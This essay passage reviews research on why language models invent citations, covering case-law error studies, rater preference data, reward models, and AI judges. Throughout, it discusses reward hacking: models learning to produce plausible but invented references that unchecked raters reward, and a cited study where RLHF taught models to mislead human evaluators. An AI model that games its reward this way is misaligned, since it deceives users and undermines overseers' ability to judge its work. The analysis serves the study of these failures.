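The largest study of rarity concerns case law. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 real cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where trials take place. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about these cases. Across all tasks with a checkable answer, the models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases.

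Prominence also mattered within the Supreme Court. Dahl and colleagues ranked its cases by how central they are in the network of citations between decisions, and errors declined as centrality rose. For every model except Llama 2, errors dropped sharply above about the 90th percentile, which suggests that these models had learned the most famous tenth of the Court's decisions much better than the rest. Among the courts of appeals, the models did well on the influential courts in New York and California but worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers usually regard as the most influential of all. A court's standing among lawyers therefore seems to be an imperfect guide to how accurate a model is about its decisions.

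Most of these errors are false details about a real case named in the question, such as the wrong court or the wrong judge. In the task closest to invention, the model had to name any case that a given opinion cites. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 failed on 83% of Supreme Court cases, 96% of appeals cases and 93% of district cases. But a failure could be either an invented case or a real one that the opinion does not cite, and the published rates do not separate the two.

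The individual tasks also show that the overall trend hides very different patterns.

| Task | Supreme Court errors | Appeals court errors | District court errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the court (GPT-4, with examples) | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Give the citation (GPT-3.5, with examples) | 64% | 92% | 94% |
| Give the citation (GPT-4, with examples) | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Quote the opinion (GPT-3.5, no examples) | 23% | 0% | 0% |
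| Quote the opinion (GPT-3.5, with examples) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The task's design makes naming the court harder for lower courts. The question included the case's citation, which shows the level of the court, so there was one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district case. Even a model that guessed at random would make many more errors on district cases than on Supreme Court cases.

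Asking for a citation is a fairer test, and on it GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 all made more errors for lower-court cases. GPT-4 made fewer when it was given examples, with an error rate of only 27% for district court cases. It is unlikely to have recalled the volume and page of obscure trial decisions better than those of Supreme Court cases.

Refusals are a more likely explanation, because Dahl and colleagues didn't count them as errors. They describe refusals as generally rare, but the results on quotations suggest that refusals were common in some tasks. When the prompt contained examples, GPT-3.5's error rate on appeals and district cases rose to 100%, so it cannot have been quoting practically all of them correctly without examples. It almost certainly refused to quote instead. It attempted quotations from Supreme Court cases more often, and so made more errors.

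GPT-3.5 probably had a high *u* for quotations from obscure cases but an *a* close to zero, because it hardly ever guessed. The examples in the prompt then raised *a* towards 1. A model that recognises obscure requests and declines them can therefore make fewer errors on rare works than on famous ones. Under the rare-knowledge account, invention rises only if the model keeps answering as the works become rarer.

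### Age, topic size and similar titles

Age is the most important other difference between rare and famous works. A new paper has had little time to collect citations or mentions, and a model has no information about a paper published after its training text ends. GPT-4.1's training text ends in June 2024, but Niimi looked up the citation counts in October 2025. A paper that became popular in those 16 months has a high count even though it appeared rarely or never in the training text. This error should obscure the true relation between frequency and accuracy, and it affects new topics most. Among Niimi's 20 topics, the model did worst on graph transformers and on LoRA, a fairly recent method for adapting large models with little compute. Requests for recent papers can therefore fail for a different reason than requests for obscure ones.

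Dahl and colleagues found the most errors on the newest and oldest Supreme Court cases, and the fewest on cases from 1953 to 1969. Recency cannot explain the errors on the oldest cases, which were available to every model. Those cases may be harder because modern writing discusses them less, though old case reports also differ in style and format.

Topic size matters because a model usually chooses which works to cite. A review of depression has thousands of papers to choose from, and the model needs to recall only 20 well-known ones. In a small field, a request for 20 references soon uses up the well-known papers. Part of the difference that Linardon and colleagues found may therefore come from the number of references they required. If they had asked for three per review, GPT-4o might have cited only real papers for every disorder. This is still a failure of recall, but it depends on how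 many known works a topic has compared with how many the user requests, not just on how rare the topic is.

Similar titles cause errors even about famous papers. Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and several surveys have titles much like these. The model's training data probably mentioned all of them very often, but the model still blended them into a paper that does not exist. More mentions help a model recall a paper only if they also help it distinguish that paper from similar ones.

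### The same gradient from unchecked ratings

The rare-knowledge account and the rater-reward account both predict a higher invention rate for rarer works, so that pattern alone can't show which is right. Under the rater-reward account, a model learns to supply references because raters like them. It can give a real reference whenever it recalls one, and needs to invent one only when its memory fails, which happens more often with rare works.

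Suppose that GPT-4o could not recall a suitable work for 7% of the references it needed on depression and 32% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. If *a*, the share of these cases in which it invents a reference, is 0.9 for both topics, the invention rates per request are about 6% and 29%, close to what Linardon and colleagues found per citation. These rates are the same whether *a* is high because raters rewarded references or because the model imitates academic writing, in which a reference always follows a claim. If better training cut *a* to 0.2, the rates would fall to 1.4% and 6.4%, but the rate for body dysmorphic disorder would still be between four and five times the rate for depression. So the ratio between the two rates can't be used to estimate *a* if *a* is the same for both topics.

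The rise in invention as the cited work gets rarer counts against one extreme version of the rater-reward account, in which a model invents references just as readily when it knows the literature as when it doesn't. GPT-4o invented only one of 35 references in its general review of depression, so it mostly cited real papers when it could, whatever its post-training rewarded.

The value of *a* may also change with rarity. Raters who do not look anything up may still notice a made-up paper on a famous subject, so they could discourage invention there and unknowingly reward it elsewhere. *a* would then be higher for rare works, and under the rater-reward account invention would rise more steeply with rarity than it would from failures of recall alone. GPT-3.5's apparent refusals to quote from obscure cases suggest instead that *a* is lower for rare works. An experiment to separate the two accounts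 has to keep the works the same and change the training, for example by asking about the same obscure but real papers before and after post-training.

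## How unchecked ratings could teach a model to invent

A chat model that cannot recall a suitable work could decline to name one. The rater-reward account is meant to explain why it often names one anyway or, in terms of the formula, why *a* stays high after post-training.

### The argument in four premises

1. Raters prefer answers with citations to answers without them.
2. Raters seldom check whether the cited works exist.
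3. The reward model learns to score citations highly without learning whether the works exist.
4. Training makes the chat model more likely to write whatever the reward model scores highly, including invented citations.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, describes invented citations as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in measure while doing worse on the goal behind it. The goal is an answer with real sources, the stand-in is an answer that looks sourced, and nobody can tell the two apart without checking. John Schulman (2023), an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, describes RLHF more generally in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

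### What raters chose and what they checked

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected ratings from crowd workers. The workers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn, and they chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers with links that did not work, although they could have found this out by clicking.

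This is good evidence that raters seldom checked, but weaker evidence that they liked citations. A worker may have preferred the rest of the answer and ignored the link. OpenAI (2022) reported in its announcement of ChatGPT that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Citations make an answer longer and make it look more thorough, so it is plausible that raters preferred them. Showing this would require comparing answers that differ only in their citations.

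For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers told crowd workers not to check facts with outside sources. The workers made 1,330 comparisons between answers about 266 common misconceptions. This was an experiment on preferences, so it doesn't show how developers instruct the raters who train their products. All of these descriptions date from 2022 and 2023, and developers may check more now.

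### What a reward model can learn about existence

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers predicts which one a rater would choose. In the version Bai and colleagues used, an answer that scores Δ higher than another has a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^−Δ) of being chosen. Suppose raters who don't check references choose an answer with a reference over an honest "I can't recall one" 80% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of about 1.39, whether the reference is real or invented, because the raters treated both alike.

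Better checking by raters would solve only part of this problem. A reward model that cannot look anything up can penalise invented references only where they read differently from real ones. Suppose 60% of references with a common surname and a generic title are invented, but only 20% of the others are. A reward model trained on carefully checked answers would learn to give generic-looking references lower scores. It would also penalise real references that look generic and miss invented ones that don't, and further training of the language model might only make its inventions more distinctive.

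Invented references differ from real ones in some ways that a model could learn. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that author names in invented references match real researchers less often than usual. Researchers could train a classifier on only the text of references to measure how well such clues separate invented references from real ones.

A reward model may also retain information about some works, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. It might recognise a famous case or detect a wrong author on a well-known paper. But the largest reward model that Bai and colleagues built had 52 billion parameters, the same as their main chat models, so it probably lacked information about many of the same obscure works. It would therefore help least with rare works, where the chat model is most likely to invent details.

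Bai and colleagues also describe a reward model that strongly preferred a false answer with a named source to an admission of ignorance. The question was how US presidential elections work. One answer apologised for not knowing and suggested a Google search. The other claimed its information came from www.usa.gov, but gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The website is real, so this is not an invented citation. The example was also the reward model's worst mistake on a test where it chose correctly 86% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had written the false answer themselves, whereas the reward model had been trained only on answers written by models.

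Naboulsi tried to isolate what a reward model might learn without information about whether citations were real. Its preference model scored answers only on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. It ranked answers from post-trained models above answers from base models 86% of the time. But 856 of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations were ties, so the model mostly rewarded quantity, and format and plausibility added almost nothing. This shows that a crude scoring rule could favour more citations, but not that any developer's reward model works this way.

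The number of citations is a poor guide to their quality. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question, of which 8.5% didn't work, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, of which 4.2% didn't work. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that writing more links causes more errors.

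### From high scores to invented citations

Reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues tested how reliable the scores remain as training continues. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a chat model using one reward model's scores and scored its answers with the other as well. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so the chat model was learning to exploit that reward model's peculiarities.

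That experiment supports the general mechanism, but it could not have detected a preference for unchecked citations, because the same group of raters supplied both halves of the data. If they all rewarded references without looking them up, both reward models would learn the same mistake and still agree.

Training also cannot reward abstention if the model never abstains. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg raises this problem in an essay on why chat models need reinforcement learning, and suggests first giving the model some sample answers that say "I don't know". If a model declines once in 1,000 attempts, even a reward model that scored declining much higher than answering would rarely have an example to score. So *a* can stay high after preference training even if raters don't favor citations.

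There is also evidence that preference training makes models more truthful. In the Anthropic study it improved large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and OpenAI said RLHF had substantially reduced untruthful output. Both results are evidence against the idea that preference training increases every kind of falsehood. They are still compatible with the four premises, because a rater can reject a familiar myth from general knowledge but has to look up an unfamiliar reference.

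### How much checking would be enough

Suppose a model cannot recall a suitable work, and abstaining earns it 0. An invented citation earns *b* if nobody checks it and costs *d* if somebody does. If *c* is the chance of a check, the average reward for inventing is

(1 − *c*) × *b* − *c* × *d*

This is positive when *c* is below *b*/(*b* + *d*). With *b* = 1 and *d* = 4, inventing citations produces a net gain on average as long as raters check fewer than 20% of them. The average gain is 0.5 if they check 10%, and the average loss is 0.5 if they check 30%.

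The threshold assumes that every check catches an invented citation. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to check citations, and it caught 78.1% of those that Naboulsi had marked by hand as invented. With a checker of that quality, inventing citations would earn a model more reward on average until the checker examined about 26% of them. According to the hand labels, about 22% of the citations the checker called invented were not, so penalties based on its results would also discourage some genuine citations.

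A model may also half remember a reference. If *q* is the chance that the reference is real, and a real one earns *b* whether or not anyone checks it, writing it pays when

(1 − *q*) × *c* < *b*/(*b* + *d*)

With *b* and *d* as before, including a reference that has an even chance of being real raises the model's expected rating if raters check fewer than 40% of references. If they check every reference, including one raises the expected rating only when it has more than an 80% chance of being real.

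Preference training rarely sets a value for *d*. Bai and colleagues let workers say how strongly they preferred an answer, but used this only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the remaining comparisons equally. A rater who discovers an invented court case can therefore only choose the other answer, just as she would over a clumsy sentence. If unchecked inventions always beat abstentions and caught ones always lose, inventing scores higher until raters check half of the comparisons. If unchecked inventions win only 80% of the time, the break-even point is 37.5%. Either way, raters would have to check far more than the 20% in the first example.

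### Raters who could have checked

Many people expect human feedback to work until models' writing becomes too difficult for humans to judge. Goldberg (2023) takes a similar view in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, arguing that made-up answers will get bad scores in the long run, so the model will learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain. This argument assumes that whoever scores the answers can recognise the made-up ones.

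Even evaluators who try sometimes cannot reliably tell good answers from bad in the time they have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after preference training. After training, the error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in one question-answering experiment, 76% in another and 90% in a programming experiment. Carelessness does not explain the rise, because evaluators used the full three minutes allowed for the questions both before and after training, and put similar or greater effort into the programs.

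Raters can usually catch an invented citation, because finding out whether a paper exists takes a few minutes at most and little expertise. People without specialist training can do this kind of work when a task requires it. In one experiment in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), crowd workers judging the truth of statements had to choose a web page as evidence and justify their verdict, and 54% of the justifications included text copied from the chosen page. If raters approved invented citations, it was mostly because they skipped a check they could have done.

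Checking references would have taken a modest amount of time. Bai and colleagues' core dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. As a rough illustration, suppose that one in ten involved references, with four references across the two answers, and that each took three minutes to look up. Checking them all would take 880 hours, or about 22 weeks of one person's full-time work. Checking a random 20% would take 176 hours. The time would still matter to a rater paid per comparison, since looking up four references would take twelve minutes, which could be longer than the comparison itself.

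Software can do some of this checking with even less effort. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* introduces urlhealth, a program that automatically requests each link and classes it as working, dead but once archived, probably invented (no page and no archived copy), or unknown. References without links are harder to check. Naboulsi's automatic verifier agreed with hand-made labels for only 46% of 50 citations, and adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96%. The combined system was right about 72% of the time on a later sample of 150 citations, which had a larger share of invented ones. Paywalls and blocked pages also left some medical references unresolved. "Could not check" therefore fairly describes some cases, but not the dead links that Anthropic's workers accepted.

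If the rater-reward account is correct, human feedback failed on a task that humans could do. Raters who are able to judge a model's output also need the time, tools and instructions to do so. A defender of human feedback could reasonably reply that, for citations, the solution is to pay for checks. But the failure would still mean that a model can learn bad habits from human feedback long before its work exceeds human ability. Invented citations would also be weak evidence about what will happen after that point, when no amount of lookup time would be enough.

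### Sample answers and benchmarks

Raters' preferences are only one way post-training could encourage invention. Models might also learn to invent by imitating sample answers, or because developers want high scores on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". The rater-reward account covers only the effect of raters' preferences.

| What encourages invention | How | Would checking every reference stop it? |
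| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample answers | The writer knew a source that the model cannot recall | No, because the samples cite real works |
| Raters' preferences | Answers that look sourced win comparisons | Mostly, if the reward model receives the results |
| Benchmarks | A wrong guess costs no more than abstaining | No, unless wrong answers lose points |

Schulman argued in a 2023 lecture that sample answers can teach a model to make things up. According to The Decoder, his example was a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. Training on the answer, *Solo*, teaches a model that knows the title to state what it knows, but it teaches a model that doesn't know the title to answer anyway. Similarly, a lawyer writing a sample answer may cite a decision she has just looked up. A model that cannot recall the decision may learn from this answer to name a case wherever a lawyer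 would.

The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* explains the same problem in terms of missing information. The writer of a sample has seen something the model hasn't, so a model imitating the writer has to guess the missing part and then act as confidently as if it had seen it. Writers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has retained. If they write "I don't know" about a fact the model does know, they teach it to withhold the answer.

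Readers of Goldberg's essay, which restates the argument, raised two objections. The first was that training may add the missing fact to the model's memory, especially if it adjusts all the parameters. Goldberg accepts that a model may memorise an individual answer, but says the samples are meant to teach behaviour that carries over to new questions. The second was that in OpenAI's own tests of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models trained only on sample answers hallucinated less than those that also had RLHF. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. Experiments that fine-tune one model on facts it does or does not know test the argument more directly.

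Schulman saw reinforcement learning as part of the remedy. He thought sample answers could show a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning could teach it when to do so. This is almost the opposite of the rater-reward account, which blames preference training. But he also acknowledged the main weakness of RLHF, which is that raters may lack the information to verify a statement, and the training rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". His argument about sample answers can therefore be right even if raters' preferences also cause invention.

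Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who adjust their models to do well on such tests will favour models that guess.

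This incentive does not depend on poor checking, since a benchmark normally marks every answer against a key. In terms of the checking threshold, *c* is 1 but *d* is 0, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 80% the penalty is 4 points, the same figures as in the example where raters check everything. (For 75% they give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

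Benchmarks are linked to invented citations only indirectly, because most of the ten benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, maths problems or programming tasks, and a model would have to carry a habit of guessing over from those to requests for references. Some writers merge this explanation with the one about raters. For example, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) present reward hacking in RLHF as a result of right-or-wrong grading in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. But raters can reward unchecked citations and benchmarks can reward guessing independently of each other.

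### Why none of this requires an intention to deceive

The four premises don't require the model to want anything or to know that a reference is false, so a model that learns to invent citations this way isn't necessarily lying. During training, the model makes many attempts at an answer, some with references and some without. If the attempts with references score higher, the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make similar text more likely. It does this whether or not anything inside the model distinguishes real references from invented ones.

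A model can also learn to invent from sample answers and benchmarks without intending to deceive. If it imitates a well-informed writer, it can reproduce the writer's confident style without having the same knowledge. Rewarding correct guesses on a test makes guessing more common, even if the model isn't trying to mislead the examiner. Goldberg writes that training on sample answers teaches a model to lie, but his argument holds even if the model only learns to answer when it doesn't know. Naboulsi likewise doesn't claim that models deceive strategically. That claim would require evidence that a model acts on a difference between what it believes and what it reports.

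## Whether people and AI judges reward citations they have not checked

The first two premises of the rater-reward argument are that raters prefer answers with citations and that they seldom check those citations. Anthropic's crowd workers accepted dead links, which mainly supports the second premise. Researchers can isolate how citations affect ratings by changing only the citations in an answer, or by collecting thousands of votes and adjusting for other differences between the answers.

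### Trust in answers with random links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) varied the citations directly in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They recruited 303 people online, who each asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. A citation was a small number that revealed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, which were the top Google results for the answer, while others got random addresses left over from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

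Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. Most of the increase came from the first citation, and even the full increase is small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of about 2.3.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, having citations adds 0.39 points and having random ones subtracts 0.27, so answers with random citations score only about 0.13 points above answers with none. They give no standard error for this difference, but it would be about 0.1 given roughly 870 ratings of answers with random citations and 1,064 of answers without any. It would be larger if one person's ten ratings tend to be alike, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

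Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%, although 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. If raters behaved the same way, they would check about half as often as the 20% at which inventing citations stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. Even moving the mouse over a citation number counted as a check. A glance like that can expose a web address about mortgages under an answer about the moon, but it is less likely to expose an invented reference, which usually fits the subject. When participants checked random citations, they rated the answers at 7.55 on average, no better than answers with no citations.

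Participants also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues think that people check when they already have doubts, but seeing a citation's address may also have caused the doubts. Checking a random citation did not noticeably lower a participant's trust in the next few answers. More citations attracted more checks. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Some of that difference may come from accidental checks, because a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers than over a single one.

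### What users of search assistants vote for

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected choices between two answers, the kind of data used in preference training. On their website, a user asks a question, two anonymous models with web search answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. They gathered 12,652 votes in seven weeks, then estimated how an answer's chance of winning depends on which model wrote it and on features such as its length and number of citations.

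The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. An answer one unit higher on the scale for number of citations, and otherwise equal, would win about 55% of the time, according to the same formula that turns reward scores into predicted choices. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which corresponds to 58%.

Miroyan and colleagues also used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Users apparently rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones.

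The analysis is correlational, so this result has several possible explanations. An answer that makes more claims tends to have more citations of every kind, so users may have voted for the extra claims and ignored the citations. The sample of 800 votes is also fairly small. The standard error of each coefficient would be at least about 0.07, so users might give supporting citations a modest advantage that is too small to detect in this sample. Many of the irrelevant citations were also close misses, where the page covered a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond its source. A user could open such a page and still not notice the problem.

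Users tended to favour answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and to reject answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the rejected answers and suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. So users may have been reacting to the source itself, or only to a less useful answer.

None of this compares an answer with citations to the same answer without them. In the closest test on Search Arena, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could not search won 90 votes, lost 126 and tied 99 against models that could. On a general chat site, where the researchers hid the citations, the version with search did no better than the version without. Visible citations may have helped the search models on Search Arena, but users there also asked more questions that needed current information, and Gemini faced different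 opponents on the two sites.

### What researchers vote for

Researchers seem harder to impress. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature. They collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The site retrieved passages from real papers and gave the same ones to both models.

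The table compares their coefficients with those from Search Arena. Each percentage is the chance that an answer wins if it is one unit ahead on that feature and otherwise equal.

| The answer has more | Search Arena users | SciArena researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
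| Text | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

The researchers cared little about how many citations an answer had, but they favoured citations that supported the text and penalised those that did not. If a developer's raters judged answers the same way, preference training would discourage at least some bad citations.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that researchers preferred answers with fewer citations. They analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which both answers had at least one citation and one answer won. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which it had more citations than its rival. Its chance rose by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5) for each standard deviation by which its sources were more diverse.

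Hou and colleagues found that researchers tended to prefer answers with fewer citations when the diversity of sources was held constant. They measure diversity by entropy, which is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources and low when it keeps returning to a few. An answer that cites four papers once each has the same diversity as one that cites the same four papers three times each, but the second has 12 citations instead of four. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did not separate new sources from repeated ones, which may be why they found a small positive coefficient for the number of citations rather than a negative one.

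An invented reference usually adds a new source, so it raises both the number of citations and their diversity. If both rise by one standard deviation, the two effects add up to a loss of about 1.8 points. But Hou and colleagues found a gain of about 5 points when they repeated the analysis on ResearchQA. This smaller collection has 169 usable comparisons, made by 31 annotators who had doctorates or were working towards them. Researchers preferred diverse sources and disliked repetition in both collections, but the net value of one more source remains uncertain.

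Some ResearchQA answers also had visible citation errors, either a number in the text with no matching entry in the reference list or an entry that the text never used. An answer's chance of winning fell by 10.1 points for each standard deviation of such mismatches (confidence interval 3 to 17 points). The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that researchers penalise citation errors they can see.

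### Why the votes differ

Expertise is one likely reason for the difference. A cardiologist can often tell, without opening a paper on blood pressure, that it does not support a claim about heart rhythm, while a member of the public may only notice that the sentence has a citation. Experts may therefore vote better without checking more citations. We cannot tell from the SciArena votes how much of the difference came from reading the sources and how much from knowing the field.

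Access to the sources also matters, but it does not ensure that people check them. SciArena and ResearchQA let researchers open the cited papers. Ding and colleagues made it very easy to look at a citation's address, but participants still ignored the citations in nine answers out of ten. When people do use sources, they may trust answers less. In an experiment presented at CHI in 2025, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

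Instructions could explain some of the rest. The SciArena researchers had an hour of training and worked on questions about the scientific literature. Search Arena users asked their own questions and voted by whatever standard they liked, and someone who wants a restaurant recommendation has little reason to check six links.

The studies also tested different effects of the number of citations. Ding and colleagues found that the first citation increased trust and the next four hardly changed it. Hou and colleagues compared only answers that already had citations, so their data cannot show whether researchers prefer some citations to none. People may want to see a source without wanting a long list. The rater-reward account requires only that they want to see a source, because it concerns a model that must either name a work or say that it cannot recall one.

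All of these studies are seriously limited as evidence about invented citations because most of the cited pages and papers were real. Search Arena users who accepted an irrelevant page failed to notice that a source did not support a claim, which is usually harder to discover than that a paper does not exist. The votes are therefore indirect evidence about invented references, and could overstate or understate how readily raters accept them. Raters who miss a subtle mismatch might still catch an invented paper if they searched for it, but raters who judge relevance from expertise might accept one with a suitable title.

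### How often researchers check references

Experts do not always check references. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, surveyed 97 researchers and received 94 valid responses. Among the respondents, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 76.7% of peer reviewers did not thoroughly check the references in the papers they reviewed. Of all respondents, 74.5% thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors.

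The true figures may be worse, because people like to appear careful. In the same survey, 86.7% said that they verified references, which is hard to reconcile with the number who admitted to copying them unchecked. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the answers as a guide to what researchers consider normal rather than a measurement of what they do. They recruited through social media and by emailing 300 people from the author lists and programme committees of leading conferences, so people who already cared about the problem may have been more likely to respond.

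Raters may have more incentive than peer reviewers to check citations. A reviewer may have 50 references to get through and usually assumes that the author has read them, whereas a rater comparing two short answers may have four and knows that a machine wrote them. Still, the survey shows that expertise and professional responsibility are not enough to make checking routine.

Xu and colleagues also found that checking can be slow. Their software flagged 2,530 references in published papers after automatic searches failed to match them. A team of 16 people took about a month to examine these by hand, with independent reviewers checking each one twice, and confirmed 739 as invalid. This was much harder than looking up a typical paper, but it shows that a few minutes per reference is an optimistic estimate for difficult cases. An invented reference can take longer to check than a real one because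 failing to find a paper in one search doesn't prove that it doesn't exist.

### From public votes to training ratings

None of these votes and trust ratings came from a developer's own training data. How closely they resemble that data depends on who the developer hires and what it tells them to do. Anthropic's crowd workers, who did little fact-checking, were probably more like Search Arena users than the SciArena researchers.

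According to Hou and colleagues, people who collect preference data often give raters vague criteria, especially when the raters are experts, and expect the reward model to infer the criteria from the raters' choices. This makes unchecked citations more dangerous, because a reward model cannot distinguish a deliberate preference from a shortcut. Hou and colleagues recommend explicit rules for judging citations, along with tools that show raters the relevant passage of a source.

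Public votes can also become training data. Miroyan and colleagues released the votes they collected and suggest that other researchers could use them to train reward models, possibly along with objective measures of accuracy. A reward model trained on the votes alone would probably score irrelevant citations about as highly as supporting ones.

Preference data on citations can change a model's behaviour, at least in small experiments. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people to compare pairs of Wikipedia sentences and choose the one that needed a citation more. People chose medical sentences most often. The researchers then trained five models on some of these choices using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. Agreement with people's choices rose by 9% to 12% relative to its previous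 level in three of the models and fell slightly in the other two.

This experiment shows that people's demand for citations depends on the subject, though it was about where citations belong and did not test whether the models would invent any. If raters particularly want sources for medical claims, a model trained on their choices may learn to cite most readily in medicine, which has a vast number of little-known papers.

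### What AI judges prefer

Expert raters are expensive and hard to recruit, so developers often use AI judges instead. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to four such judges. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general chat models. Skywork's developer trained it specifically to compare answers, which makes it the most like a reward model. The researchers prompted all four to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and the appropriate use of citations, but none could open the sources.

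The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for each standard deviation by which it exceeds its rival.

| Judge | More diverse sources | More citations | Longer text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (not significant) | +11.1 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (not significant) | +9.4 |
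| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |

All four AI judges preferred diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did, even though they could not look at the sources. A model trained on their choices could therefore earn a higher score by naming more works, as long as it did not repeat them too often. But only Gemma's estimate for the number of citations was positive, and Skywork penalised large numbers of citations heavily. A developer's choice of judge could therefore decide whether a model learns to give long or short reference lists.

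On ResearchQA, the researchers strongly disliked mismatches between the text and the reference list, but the AI judges did not. The estimate was −10.1 points for the researchers, −2.3 for Gemma (not significant) and almost exactly zero for Llama. A judge can find this error without a search engine by comparing the text with the list, so AI judges can miss faulty citations even when they have all the information they need.

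Hou and colleagues then took one answer from each ResearchQA pair and altered its references in one of four ways, leaving its text unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles, replacing the years with wrong past years, and replacing them with future years each lowered the judges' preference for the answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the links so that each title had another paper's address lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

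The judges do read reference lists, but they respond most to visible damage. An invented reference has a fluent title and a believable year, so it gives a judge few of the clues that had the largest effects in this experiment. A mismatched link, which looks normal until someone opens it, had the smallest effect. The judges also penalised wrong past years more than future years, although a paper dated in the future is obviously impossible. If they had been assessing whether the references could be real, future years should have drawn the larger penalty.

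In a related experiment, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) had seven models judge true and false claims, each with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Fabricated citations raised the models' error rates on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points, and real citations also raised them in six of the seven models.

Errors on true claims did not fall, as they should have if the models had simply trusted anything with a citation. On false claims, fabricated citations made three of the seven models more accurate and three less accurate, and had no clear effect on the seventh. Khurana and colleagues suggest that some models treat a citation as a reason to doubt a claim and others as a reason to believe it. Some of the errors on true claims may have occurred because a model rightly doubted the citation and then doubted the claim as well. The journal's prestige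 made almost no difference.

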